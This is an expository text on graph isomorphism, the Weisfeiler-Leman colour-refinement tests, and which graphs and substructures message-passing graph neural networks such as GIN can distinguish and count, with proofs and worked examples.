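# Graph isomorphism and substructure-counting benchmarks for graph neural networks

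## Graphs, isomorphism and message-passing networks

A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and a set of links between pairs of them, called edges. Chemists treat a molecule as a graph of atoms linked by bonds, and sociologists treat a circle of friends as a graph of people linked by friendship. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input and returns a prediction, such as whether a molecule is toxic.

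Different designs of these networks can tell apart different graphs and count different small patterns. Researchers measure these differences with two kinds of synthetic task. In a pattern-counting benchmark, a network trains on random graphs to predict how many copies of a pattern, such as a triangle, each graph contains, and its score is its error on graphs outside the training set. In a pair-separation benchmark, the network receives pairs of structurally different graphs that simpler networks confuse, and its score reflects how many pairs it tells apart.

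### Graphs and isomorphism

Two nodes that share an edge are neighbours, and the degree of a node is the number of its neighbours. In a regular graph, every node has the same degree. A subgraph consists of some of a graph's nodes and some of the edges among them. Subgraph counts depend heavily on whether a subgraph may leave out edges among the nodes it keeps, which a later section discusses. Nodes and edges can also carry features, such as the element of an atom or the type of a bond. The graphs below have undirected edges and, unless stated otherwise, no features.

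Computers usually store a graph as an adjacency matrix $A$, a square table in which $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. Filling in the table requires numbering the nodes, and the numbering is arbitrary. For example, suppose five nodes are placed on a circle and numbered 1 to 5 in order. Joining each node to the next gives a pentagon, while joining each node to the one two places on gives a five-pointed star. The drawings and the matrices differ, but both graphs are a single closed loop through five nodes. The star's loop visits 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and then returns to 1, so renaming the pentagon's nodes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 turns its edges into the star's edges.

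Such a renaming is called an isomorphism. It matches the nodes of one graph one-to-one with the nodes of another, so that two nodes are neighbours exactly when their matches are neighbours. If the graphs have features, those must match too. Two graphs are isomorphic if there is an isomorphism between them, and for nearly every purpose they are the same graph.

Showing that two graphs are not isomorphic requires finding a property on which they differ. The obvious properties can match even when the graphs are not isomorphic. For example, a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six nodes and six edges, and every node has degree 2. Either the number of connected components (one versus two) or the number of triangles (zero versus two) distinguishes them.

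### How hard the isomorphism problem is

The graph isomorphism problem is to decide whether two given graphs are isomorphic. Trying every matching of their nodes is impractical, since two graphs of 20 nodes have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ matchings. Checking a proposed matching is quick, which puts the problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Most natural problems in NP are known either to have polynomial-time algorithms or to be NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class. Neither has been proved for graph isomorphism, and *Combinatorial optimization with bounded subdeterminants* (November 2026) still lists both questions as open.

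From 1983 until 2015, the best general bound for graphs of $n$ nodes was $\exp(O(\sqrt{n\log n}))$ steps. In 2015, László Babai announced a quasi-polynomial algorithm. *Groups, Graphs, Algorithms* (Babai, 2018) defines a quasi-polynomial function as one of the form $\exp(p(\log n))$ for some polynomial $p$. Such a function can outgrow every fixed power of $n$, but it stays far below the old bound on large graphs. Harald Helfgott found an error in one subroutine, Babai repaired it in January 2017, and Helfgott's exposition of the corrected algorithm gives the explicit bound $\exp(O((\log n)^3))$. In November 2026, *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) lowered the bound to $\exp(O((\log n)^2))$, or $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is still not polynomial.

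AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026, so the status of whether graph isomorphism has a polynomial-time algorithm could change quickly. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, has 40 headings in theoretical computer science. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but no polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism. No one has proved that such an algorithm cannot exist, either. Such a proof would show that P ≠ NP, because graph isomorphism is in NP, and on 3 December 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described P versus NP as open in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

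These results concern the worst case, and Babai notes that the theory has little relevance to practical computation, where existing software packages are remarkably efficient. Eugene Luks proved in 1980 that isomorphism can be decided in polynomial time for graphs whose degrees stay below a fixed limit, which include the graphs of ordinary molecules. A simple refinement procedure, described in the next section, settles almost all graphs in linear time. Since deciding isomorphism doesn't require a neural network, the benchmarks use it to test the networks, with pairs of graphs that the designers already know to be isomorphic or not.

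### Message passing

Most graph neural networks in common use are message-passing networks. Each node holds a vector of numbers, and each layer of the network updates every node's vector from the vectors of its neighbours. Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, a 2020 conference paper that returns often below, write one layer as

$$m_i^{(t+1)}=\sum_{j\in N(i)}M_t\big(h_i^{(t)},h_j^{(t)},e_{i,j}\big),\qquad h_i^{(t+1)}=U_t\big(h_i^{(t)},m_i^{(t+1)}\big).$$

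Here $h_i^{(t)}$ is the vector of node $i$ after $t$ layers, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{i,j}$ is the feature of the edge between $i$ and $j$. The message function $M_t$ produces one message for each neighbour, the sum adds the messages up, and the update function $U_t$ combines the total with the node's old vector. The first vectors $h_i^{(0)}$ are the node features, or the same constant everywhere if there are none. After the last layer, $T$, a readout function turns the whole collection of node vectors into one prediction:

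$$\hat y=R\big(\{h_i^{(T)}: i\in V\}\big),$$

where $V$ is the set of nodes and the braces stand for a multiset, a collection in which repeats count but order does not. Training adjusts the weights inside $M_t$, $U_t$ and $R$.

In a simple example, every node starts at 1, each message is the neighbour's current number, and the update adds the sum of the messages to the node's own number. On a path of three nodes, the two ends go to 2 and the middle to 3 after one layer, then to 5 and 7 after two. A readout that sums the nodes gives 17. On a triangle, every node goes to 3 and then to 9, and the readout gives 27. Even this crude network therefore distinguishes the path from the triangle. Information travels one edge per layer, so after $T$ layers a node's vector can depend only on what lies within $T$ steps of it.

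The layer uses a sum and the readout uses a multiset because the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary. A molecule of ten atoms has 3,628,800 possible numberings, and its toxicity is the same under all of them. An ordinary neural network that read the adjacency matrix row by row could give different answers for the same molecule under two numberings, and would have to learn from examples that the answers should match. A message-passing network does not have to learn this, because renumbering the nodes changes neither the sums nor the multiset. A function $f$ with this property is called permutation-invariant, meaning that $f(\pi^{\top}G\pi)=f(G)$ for every matrix $G$ and every reordering $\pi$ of the nodes.

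The same calculation gives the hexagon and the two triangles the same output. Every node starts at 1 and has two neighbours, so in both graphs every node goes to 3 and then to 9, and both readouts give 54. Choosing other functions does not help, because if all twelve nodes hold the same vector before a layer, each receives the same two messages and all twelve hold the same vector after it. The readout therefore gets six copies of the same vector from either graph. Adding the node numbers as features could make the outputs differ, but the prediction would then depend on the numbering again.

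### Why separating graphs matters for prediction

If a network gives two graphs the same output under every choice of weights, no amount of training data will let it label them differently. For example, the hexagon contains 0 triangles and the pair of triangles contains 2, but a message-passing network must return the same count for both. The count that minimizes squared error over the two graphs is 1, which is off by 1 on each.

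The converse is less obvious, because a network that separates two graphs may give them outputs of 0.31 and 0.32 rather than the labels a chemist wants. In *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved a converse for classes of networks that separate every pair of non-isomorphic graphs. Let $\mathcal C$ be a class of permutation-invariant functions on graphs with a fixed number of nodes, for example all the functions that one architecture computes as its weights vary. The class discriminates all graphs if, for every non-isomorphic pair $G_1,G_2$, it contains some $h$ with $h(G_1)\neq h(G_2)$. The function $h$ can differ from pair to pair. The class is universally approximating if, for every permutation-invariant target $f$ and every tolerance $\epsilon>0$, it contains a function that stays within $\epsilon$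 of $f$ on every graph.

The second property implies the first. Let $f$ be 1 on graphs isomorphic to $G_1$ and 0 on all others. A function within 0.1 of $f$ returns at least 0.9 on $G_1$ and at most 0.1 on $G_2$, so it separates them.

For the other direction, Chen and colleagues allow a small ordinary network that takes the outputs of several members of $\mathcal C$ as inputs. The construction uses the fact that there are finitely many graphs when there are finitely many possible features.

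1. Fix a graph $G$. For each graph $G'$ not isomorphic to it, pick an $h_{G'}$ in $\mathcal C$ that separates the two. Form $d_G(X)=\sum_{G'}|h_{G'}(X)-h_{G'}(G)|$. This is 0 when $X$ is isomorphic to $G$ and positive otherwise, so it acts as a detector for $G$.
2. Let $\delta$ be the smallest positive value that $d_G$ takes. The function $b_G(X)=\max(0,\,1-d_G(X)/\delta)$ is then 1 on $G$ and 0 on every graph not isomorphic to it.
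3. Take one representative $G$ of each isomorphism class and add up $f(G)\,b_G(X)$. The total equals $f(X)$ for every $X$.

Two extra layers are enough for this. When features vary continuously over a bounded range, the theorem requires continuous functions in $\mathcal C$ and three extra layers.

The result is exact, but the construction needs a lookup table with one entry for each isomorphism class, and there are just over 12 million classes of featureless graphs on ten nodes. Some architectures provably approximate every invariant function, but the one that Chen and colleagues discuss in 2019 does so with tensors (arrays with several indices) whose order grows as $n(n-1)/2$. At ten nodes, such a tensor has 45 indices and $10^{45}$ entries. The complexity of graph isomorphism suggests that an efficient alternative is unlikely to be found soon. If one invariant network with fixed weights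 ran in polynomial time on graphs of every size and separated every non-isomorphic pair, comparing its outputs on two graphs would be a polynomial-time isomorphism test, which nobody has found.

Practical architectures therefore fail to separate some pairs of graphs. Chen and colleagues use sigma-algebras, a concept from measure theory, to describe which pairs an architecture can separate. In plain terms, an architecture sorts all graphs into bins, and two graphs share a bin if no choice of weights separates them. With some extra layers, it can approximate any function that is constant on each bin, and no others. One architecture is stronger than another if its bins are finer, and researchers call this kind of strength expressivity.

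Counting can also be defined by which graphs a class of functions can tell apart. In their paper on substructures, Chen and colleagues say that a class can count a pattern if, whenever two graphs contain different numbers of copies, some function in the class gives them different outputs. They prove that this is equivalent to approximating the count itself. They prefer counts to isomorphism as a measure because simple refinement already separates almost all pairs of graphs, so message-passing networks look close to perfect by the isomorphism standard and developing stronger ones could seem pointless. Counts of small patterns are directly relevant to chemistry and social networks, and message passing cannot count some very simple ones.

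### Representing, learning and generalising

The theorems in the last few paragraphs refer to "some function in the class", so they establish only whether suitable weights exist. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on a finite set of examples, and it can settle on a poor solution even when a perfect one exists. Computers also round numbers, so two outputs that differ in theory may be equal in practice. Realised expressivity is what an implemented network separates with its actual weights and finite precision, and it can be much lower than the architecture's expressivity.

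A model that counts triangles accurately on some graphs may not generalize to others. The lookup table above gives exact triangle counts for ten-node graphs but has no entry for a graph of eleven nodes. A trained network can have a milder form of this problem. It may reach a low error on random graphs of the size and density it trained on by relying on a feature that correlates with the triangle count there, such as the number of edges, and then fail on graphs where that correlation doesn't hold.

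If no weights allow a network to distinguish the hexagon from the two triangles, no training method or amount of data will enable it to do so. Even if suitable weights exist, the network may still score badly because of the optimiser or the training set. A good score on one collection of graphs does not necessarily mean that the network has learned a rule for counting.

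## The Weisfeiler-Leman tests and the networks that match them

In 1968 Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman described a way of comparing graphs that closely resembles message passing. Their procedure gives every node a colour, then repeatedly recolours each node according to the colours of its neighbours. Researchers call it colour refinement, or 1-WL. Morris, Lipman and colleagues (2021), in *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning*, a survey, write one round as

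$$c_{t+1}(v)=\text{Relabel}\big(c_t(v),\ \{c_t(u):u\in N(v)\}\big).$$

$c_t(v)$ is the colour of node $v$ after $t$ rounds, and the braces again stand for a multiset. Relabel assigns a new colour to each distinct combination of old colour and neighbours' colours, so two nodes still share a colour only if they match on both. The initial colours are the node features, or the same colour for every node if there are no features.

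To compare two graphs, one runs the procedure on both with the same Relabel. If some colour ever appears on different numbers of nodes in the two graphs, they are not isomorphic. The procedure stops when a round adds no colours, because further rounds would only rename the existing ones. If the colour counts still match then, the graphs may or may not be isomorphic. Every round before the last adds at least one colour, so a graph of $n$ nodes needs at most $n$ rounds, and some graphs need $n-1$. A careful implementation takes $O(n+m\log n)$ steps, where $m$ is the number of edges.

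### Colour refinement on two pairs of graphs

A path of five nodes has the same node degrees as a triangle plus a separate edge. Both graphs have four edges, with three nodes of degree 2 and two of degree 1.

| Round | Path of five nodes | Triangle and separate edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 white | 5 white |
| 1 | 3 red (two white neighbours), 2 blue (one white neighbour) | 3 red, 2 blue |
| 2 | 1 red with two red neighbours, 2 red with one red and one blue neighbour, 2 blue with a red neighbour | 3 red with two red neighbours, 2 blue with a blue neighbour |

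The first round only recovers the degrees, which match in the two graphs. In the second round, the blue nodes of the path have red neighbours, while the blue nodes of the separate edge have blue neighbours, so the colour counts differ and the test separates the graphs.

Like message passing, 1-WL cannot distinguish the hexagon from the two separate triangles, even though their triangle counts differ. All twelve nodes start white and have two white neighbours, so they still share one colour after the first round, and the procedure stops.

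This happens because a colour after $t$ rounds encodes a tree of depth $t$. The root is the node itself, and the children of each node in the tree are all its neighbours in the graph, including the one it was reached from. A walk around a triangle returns to its start after three steps and a walk around a hexagon after six, but the tree doesn't mark repeated nodes, so both graphs unroll into the same tree.

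The same thing happens with any two regular graphs that have the same number of nodes and the same degree. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) gives the example of a ten-node cycle and two five-node cycles. It can also happen within one graph. If a graph consists of a triangle and a separate four-node cycle, all seven nodes keep the same colour.

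### Why message passing cannot do better

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) and *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) proved that no message-passing network can separate two graphs that 1-WL cannot separate. The proof shows that if two nodes, even in different graphs, have the same colour after $t$ rounds of 1-WL, they have the same vector after $t$ layers, whatever the weights.

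1. Before the first layer, nodes with the same colour have the same features, and therefore the same vector.
2. Suppose the claim holds after $t$ rounds, and let $u$ and $v$ have the same colour after round $t+1$. Relabel never merges different combinations, so $u$ and $v$ already had the same colour, and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. By assumption, $u$ and $v$ then have equal vectors and their neighbours have equal multisets of vectors. The network applies the same functions to both nodes, so the results are equal too.
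3. If 1-WL confuses two graphs, each colour appears equally often in both after every round. The two graphs then have the same multiset of node vectors, and the readout returns the same output for both.

The argument holds for any choice of message, update and readout functions, so wider layers, more layers or cleverer weighting of the neighbours cannot remove the limit. It does depend on the starting vectors. Using node numbers or random numbers as features would break the first step, and random numbers usually also make the outputs vary from run to run. If edges have features, the proof still works provided Relabel pairs each neighbour's colour with the feature of the connecting edge.

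### How GIN reaches the limit

A network can fail to separate graphs that 1-WL separates if it merges combinations that Relabel would keep apart. Xu and colleagues prove that if a network's layers and readout are injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, then with enough layers it separates every pair of graphs that 1-WL separates.

The hard part is being injective on multisets. Summing the neighbours' raw numbers fails because $\{1,1,1,1,1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ both sum to 5. Multiplying each number by a weight matrix and setting negative entries to zero before summing also fails, because the two totals are equal for every choice of matrix. Morgan's 1965 method for indexing molecules had a related weakness. It repeatedly replaced each atom's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, which lost information, as Morris and colleagues note in their survey.

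Sums become injective if one first encodes the colours suitably. Number the possible colours 1, 2, 3 and so on, write $Z(x)$ for the number of colour $x$, and choose $N$ larger than the number of neighbours any node can have. Then set

$$f(x)=N^{-Z(x)}.$$

With $N=10$, the first three colours become 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Two neighbours of colour 1 and one of colour 3 add up to 0.201, whose digits give the count of each colour. No digit can overflow, because a node has at most nine neighbours.

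The layer must also keep the node's own colour apart from those of its neighbours. If it simply added everything together, a node of colour 1 with one neighbour of colour 2 would give 0.11, and so would a node of colour 2 with one neighbour of colour 1. Xu and colleagues therefore weight the node's own term:

$$h(c,X)=(1+\epsilon)f(c)+\sum_{x\in X}f(x),$$

where $c$ is the node's colour, $X$ is the multiset of its neighbours' colours, and $\epsilon$ is irrational. Suppose two different combinations $(c,X)$ and $(c',X')$ gave the same value. If $c=c'$, the own terms cancel and the two neighbour sums would have to be equal, which the encoding rules out. If $c\neq c'$, rearranging the equation puts $\epsilon\,(f(c)-f(c'))$ on one side and a finite sum of rational numbers on the other. The first is irrational and the second is rational, so they cannot be equal.

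The Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN, turns this formula into a layer:

$$h_v^{(t+1)}=\text{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v^{(t)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(t)}\Big).$$

The MLP, a small neural network with trainable weights, can turn the total into a new colour and encode that colour for the next layer's sum. The readout adds up the final vectors. With suitable weights, GIN therefore separates exactly the same pairs of graphs as 1-WL. Many implementations fix $\epsilon$ at 0. Xu and colleagues found that this version fitted their training data equally well, and they say it is weaker only on some rather contrived graphs.

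In *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, Morris and colleagues prove that an even simpler layer than GIN's can also reach the 1-WL limit. The layer multiplies the node's own vector by one weight matrix and the sum of its neighbours' vectors by another, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. For any given graph, some choice of weights reproduces the colours of 1-WL, provided that the initial encoding gives different labels linearly independent vectors.

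The proof of GIN's guarantee assumes that the possible features are countable and that the number of neighbours is bounded. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) reports later work showing that if features can be any real numbers, a node needs as many aggregators as it has neighbours, instead of just one. The encoding also needs high numerical precision. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven decimal digits, so a neighbour of the twelfth colour, encoded as $10^{-12}$, would be lost when added to 0.1. Giving each colour its own coordinate in the vector avoids this, but the vector then needs as many coordinates as there are colours.

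### What the mean and the maximum lose

Several widely used networks combine the neighbours' vectors without summing them. The Graph Convolutional Network (GCN) averages them, and one version of GraphSAGE takes the largest value in each coordinate.

| Neighbours of two nodes | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a,a\}$ and $\{a,a,a\}$ | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,b,b\}$ | 0.11 and 0.12 | 0.055 and 0.04 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
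| $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,a,b,b\}$ | 0.11 and 0.22 | 0.055 and 0.055 | 0.1 and 0.1 |

Changing the encoding does not help the mean or the maximum distinguish the pairs on which they fail, because the mean preserves only the proportions of the colours and the maximum preserves at most which colours occur. In a graph without node features, all nodes start with the same vector, so both operations return that vector at every node that has a neighbour. The network therefore never distinguishes these nodes by degree and cannot carry out even the first round of colour refinement.

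Xu and colleagues tested this on two collections of Reddit discussion threads, in which the nodes are users, edges join users who replied to one another, and every node has the same feature. The task was to identify the community a thread came from. GIN with $\epsilon=0$ was right 92.4% of the time with two classes and 57.5% with five. Networks that averaged over neighbours scored 50.0% and 20.0%, the same as guessing. These networks gave every thread the same answer, partly because their readout also averaged over the nodes. A summing readout would at least have preserved the number of users. With node degrees as features, a network that averaged scored 71.2% and 41.3%. On the other seven datasets, where the nodes had chemical labels or degrees as features, averaging with an MLP came within six percentage points of GIN and beat it on one.

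### Colouring tuples of nodes

For $k\geq 2$, k-WL extends 1-WL by colouring every ordered $k$-tuple $(v_1,\dots,v_k)$ of nodes, including tuples that repeat a node. Two tuples start with the same colour if their entries, matched in order, have the same features, the same repetitions and the same edges between them. In a graph without features, pairs start with one of three colours: one for a node listed twice, one for two neighbours, and one for two different nodes that are not neighbours.

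Write $\mathbf v[w/j]$ for the tuple $\mathbf v$ with its $j$-th entry replaced by the node $w$. One round of k-WL is

$$c_{t+1}(\mathbf v)=\text{Relabel}\Big(c_t(\mathbf v),\ \{c_t(\mathbf v[w/1]):w\in V\},\ \dots,\ \{c_t(\mathbf v[w/k]):w\in V\}\Big).$$

The folklore version, k-FWL, makes the same replacements but groups the results by the node $w$:

$$c_{t+1}(\mathbf v)=\text{Relabel}\Big(c_t(\mathbf v),\ \big\{\big(c_t(\mathbf v[w/1]),\dots,c_t(\mathbf v[w/k])\big):w\in V\big\}\Big).$$

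The hexagon and the two triangles show how much the grouping matters. Each graph has 6 pairs that repeat a node, 12 ordered pairs of neighbours and 18 ordered pairs of non-neighbours. For a pair $(u,v)$, 2-WL lists the colours of the pairs $(w,v)$ over all nodes $w$, and separately lists the colours of the pairs $(u,w)$. In both graphs, each list contains one pair that repeats a node, two pairs of neighbours and three pairs of non-neighbours. Since these lists are the same for every pair, 2-WL never refines its initial colouring and, like 1-WL, cannot distinguish the two graphs.

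2-FWL keeps the colours of $(w,v)$ and $(u,w)$ paired for each $w$, so the multiset determines how many nodes $w$ are neighbours of both $u$ and $v$. Adjacent nodes have one common neighbour in a triangle and none in a hexagon, so 2-FWL separates the graphs in one round. 3-WL separates them before any update because its initial colours distinguish ordered triples that form a triangle, and one graph has 12 of these while the other has none.

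Both versions stop when a round adds no colours, then compare how many tuples of each colour the two graphs have. The time and memory required rise quickly with $k$. A graph of 30 nodes has 900 pairs, 27,000 triples and 810,000 quadruples, while a graph of 1,000 nodes has a billion triples. Morris and colleagues give a running time of $O(k^2n^{k+1}\log n)$ for k-FWL. The folklore version uses less memory for the same separating power, which is why the Provably Powerful Graph Network (PPGN) can match 3-WL while storing vectors only for pairs of nodes.

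### Two numbering schemes

For $k\geq2$, k-FWL has the same power as (k+1)-WL. Some papers write "k-WL" for the folklore version, so the same label can mean two different tests.

| k-WL | k-FWL | Label in papers that write "k-WL" for k-FWL |
|---|---|---|
| 1-WL and 2-WL (equally strong) | none, since $k$ starts at 2 | 1-WL |
| 3-WL | 2-FWL | 2-WL |
| 4-WL | 3-FWL | 3-WL |
| (k+1)-WL | k-FWL | k-WL |

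*Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* uses the numbering in the first column. Akbari, Souza and Garg (2026), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Topological Neural Networks*, use the numbering in the last column and call the other version "oblivious k-WL". They first match their k-WL with a logic of $k+1$ variables, which is correct in their numbering, but later in the same section they match it with a logic of $k$ variables, which is correct only in the oblivious numbering. A reader can tell which numbering a paper uses by checking whether its 2-WL separates the hexagon from the two triangles, since only the folklore version does.

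### The link to counting logic

In 1992 Jin-Yi Cai, Martin Fürer and Neil Immerman proved that the tests correspond exactly to a family of logical languages. The language $C^k$ can express that two nodes are equal, that they are neighbours, or that a node has a given feature. It combines these statements using "and", "not" and quantifiers of the form "there are at least $N$ nodes $x$ such that". It has only $k$ variables, but a sentence can reuse them. Two graphs satisfy the same sentences of $C^{k+1}$ exactly when k-FWL fails to separate them. In the numbering of the first column, k-WL therefore corresponds to $C^k$ for $k\geq2$, and 1-WL to $C^2$.

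The two pairs of graphs from the start show the difference between two variables and three. One sentence that is true of the five-node path and false of the triangle with a separate edge is

$$\exists x\,\Big(\exists^{=1}y\,E(x,y)\ \wedge\ \exists y\,\big(E(x,y)\wedge\exists^{\geq2}x\,E(y,x)\big)\Big),$$

where $E(x,y)$ means that $x$ and $y$ are neighbours. It says that some node has exactly one neighbour, and that this neighbour has at least two. By the time the sentence counts the neighbours of $y$ it no longer needs the first node, so it can use the name $x$ again. A triangle is different, because "$x$, $y$ and $z$ are all neighbours of one another" needs all three names at once. The theorem guarantees that no two-variable sentence, however long, separates the hexagon from the two triangles.

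Proofs about these languages often use an equivalent game, which Akbari and colleagues describe. Two players have $k$ pairs of pebbles and two graphs. In each round, Player I selects a set of nodes in one graph, and Player II selects an equally large set in the other. Player I puts a pebble on a node of Player II's set, and Player II puts the matching pebble on a node of Player I's set. Player I wins as soon as the two graphs differ in which pebbles share a node or which are on neighbouring nodes. If Player II can keep playing forever, no sentence of $C^k$ separates the graphs.

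### Graphs that defeat any fixed k

Some failures remain at $k = 3$. In a strongly regular graph, all nodes have the same degree, and the number of common neighbours of two nodes depends only on whether they are adjacent. 2-FWL counts precisely these quantities in its first round, so its three initial colours never split. 3-WL therefore cannot separate two strongly regular graphs with the same parameters. Morris and colleagues show two such graphs with 16 nodes of degree 6, in which every two nodes have two common neighbours.

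Non-isomorphic graphs that 4-WL and higher tests cannot distinguish are much harder to find. In the same 1992 paper, Cai, Fürer and Immerman gave a construction that produces them for every $k$. It starts from a connected base graph, such as one where every node has degree 3.

1. Replace each base node by a small graph called a gadget. For each edge at the base node, the gadget has two outer nodes, labelled 0 and 1. It also has one inner node for each way of selecting an even number of those edges. With three edges there are four selections: none of them, or any two. Join each inner node to outer node 1 for the edges in its selection and to outer node 0 for the others.
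2. For each edge of the base graph, link the outer nodes of the two gadgets straight across, 0 to 0 and 1 to 1.
3. Make a second copy of the whole graph, but twist one edge by linking 0 to 1 and 1 to 0.

The two graphs are not isomorphic. In the untwisted graph, one can pick an inner node from each gadget so that the picks agree along every edge, by taking the empty selection everywhere. In the twisted graph this is impossible. If such picks existed, each straight edge would contribute 0 or 2 to the total size of the selections, because it belongs to both selections or to neither, and the twisted edge would contribute 1. The total would be odd, yet every selection has an even size. This rules out isomorphisms that map each gadget to its own copy, and giving each gadget its own colour rules out all others.

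The twist is hard to find because it has no fixed place. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on two edges of a gadget keeps even selections even, so the gadget stays the same, but the swap can move a twist from one edge to the other. Repeated swaps can move the twist along any path in the base graph. In the pebble game, Player II can keep the twist away from the pebbled gadgets as long as a few pebbles cannot cut the base graph into small pieces. Well-connected base graphs make this possible for any $k$, and the number of nodes in the resulting graphs need only grow in proportion to $k$. For each $k$ there is a pair of graphs that k-FWL cannot distinguish but (k+1)-FWL can.

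When the base graph is a triangle, each gadget has two inner nodes and four outer nodes, which form two separate strands of three nodes. Straight links join the strands into two cycles of nine nodes, and one twist merges them into a single cycle of eighteen. Shrinking each strand to one node gives a familiar pair of graphs, two triangles without the twist and a hexagon with it.

No fixed $k$ therefore decides isomorphism for all graphs, but one can be enough for a restricted class. For instance, 3-FWL, and hence 4-WL, identifies every planar graph, that is, every graph that can be drawn on paper without crossing edges. Morris and colleagues point out that this class includes a large portion of molecules.

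## What it means to count a pattern, and what message passing can count

A triangle contains three paths of three nodes if a copy of a pattern may leave out edges among its nodes, since deleting any one of the triangle's three edges leaves such a path. If a copy must keep all the edges among its nodes, the triangle contains none, because the two ends of a three-node path are not neighbours and every two nodes in a triangle are.

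Chen and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on substructures, give each reading its own symbol. The subgraph count $C_S(G,P)$ is the number of subgraphs of $G$ isomorphic to the pattern $P$. The induced-subgraph count $C_I(G,P)$ is the number of node sets in $G$ that form a copy of $P$ when every edge of $G$ between those nodes is included. For the path in the triangle, $C_S=3$ and $C_I=0$. Both numbers count copies, so a path counts once even though it can be read from either end.

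Every induced copy is also a subgraph, so $C_I$ never exceeds $C_S$, but it can be much smaller. A tailed triangle is a triangle with a fourth node attached to one corner. Four nodes that are all neighbours of one another contain 12 tailed triangles as subgraphs (four triangles, each with three corners for the tail) and no induced ones. The two counts are equal for cliques, such as the triangle, because a clique has no missing edges for the larger graph to fill in.

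Lanzinger and Barceló (2023), in *On the Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Test for Graph Motif Parameters*, stress that each kind of count is a weighted sum of counts of the other kind, a fact they trace to László Lovász in 1967. For the three-node path the sum is short:

$$C_S(G,\text{path})=C_I(G,\text{path})+3\,C_S(G,\text{triangle}).$$

Three nodes that contain a path either have only its two edges or form a triangle, and each triangle contributes three paths.

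### The definition of being able to count

Let $\mathcal G$ be a set of graphs and $\mathcal F$ a class of functions on them, such as those of one architecture. By Chen and colleagues' definition, $\mathcal F$ is able to subgraph-count $P$ on $\mathcal G$ if

$$C_S(G_1,P)\neq C_S(G_2,P)\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{some } f\in\mathcal F \text{ has } f(G_1)\neq f(G_2)$$

for all $G_1,G_2$ in $\mathcal G$. Replacing $C_S$ with $C_I$ gives the definition for induced counts. An isomorphism test is able to count $P$ if it separates every two graphs whose counts differ.

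None of these functions has to return the count. For example, a class whose only member returns a billionth of the number of triangles satisfies the definition, although its error on a triangle-counting benchmark would be large. When $\mathcal G$ is finite, a few extra layers can turn separation into an approximation of the count, as in the theorem on universal approximation. Message-passing networks don't need these as separate layers, because several networks side by side are equivalent to one wider network, whose readout can include the extra layers.

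The definition therefore concerns only whether suitable weights exist, not the error of a trained network. Chen and colleagues list optimisation and generalisation as questions their theory does not address.

Negative results have a different limitation. A class of networks is considered unable to count a pattern if it cannot distinguish a single pair of graphs with different counts, even if its networks count the pattern almost exactly on every graph anyone is likely to collect.

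### Stars and pairs of edges

A star is a centre node with some number of leaves attached to it. When there are at least two leaves, only one node can be the centre, and any $k$ of its neighbours can serve as the leaves. The number of $k$-leaf stars is therefore

$$C_S(G,k\text{-leaf star})=\sum_{v\in V}\binom{\deg v}{k}\qquad(k\geq2).$$

A node of degree 4, for example, is the centre of six two-leaf stars and four three-leaf stars. (For $k=1$ the star is a single edge, which the sum counts once from each end.)

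One layer of message passing can compute this. Each node receives the number 1 from every neighbour and sums these messages to get its degree, the update function converts the degree into the binomial coefficient, and the readout adds up the results.

Message passing can also count stars whose nodes have features. To count occurrences of a carbon atom with two hydrogen leaves, a network adds $\binom h2$ for each carbon with $h$ hydrogen neighbours and 0 for every other atom. Chen and colleagues prove the general case by noting that a node's contribution depends only on its own feature and the multiset of its neighbours' features.

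Degrees also determine the number of pairs of disjoint edges. Two edges either share a node, in which case they form a two-leaf star, or they don't. In a graph with $m$ edges, the number of disjoint pairs is

$$\binom m2-\sum_{v\in V}\binom{\deg v}{2}.$$

Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues (2018) proved in *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* that 1-WL can subgraph-count only stars and pairs of disjoint edges on featureless graphs. Adding isolated nodes to a pattern does not change whether 1-WL can count it. The counts of all these patterns follow from the list of node degrees, which a network has after one layer. More layers let it separate more graphs but do not make any other pattern countable.

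The proof gives a confusing pair for every other pattern. Suppose first that the pattern has $p$ nodes and contains a cycle. A clique of $p$ nodes contains the pattern, and all its nodes have degree $p-1$. Some other graphs also have degree $p-1$ at every node, but all their cycles are longer than the one in the pattern. We can take copies of the clique and copies of one of these other graphs so that both collections have the same number of nodes. 1-WL confuses the two collections because they are regular graphs of the same size and degree, but only the collection of cliques contains the pattern.

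Trees that contain a four-node path need another construction. Arvind and colleagues fold the tree so that part of the path closes into a triangle. When the tree is the four-node path itself, this produces the hexagon, which contains six such paths, and the two separate triangles, which contain none.

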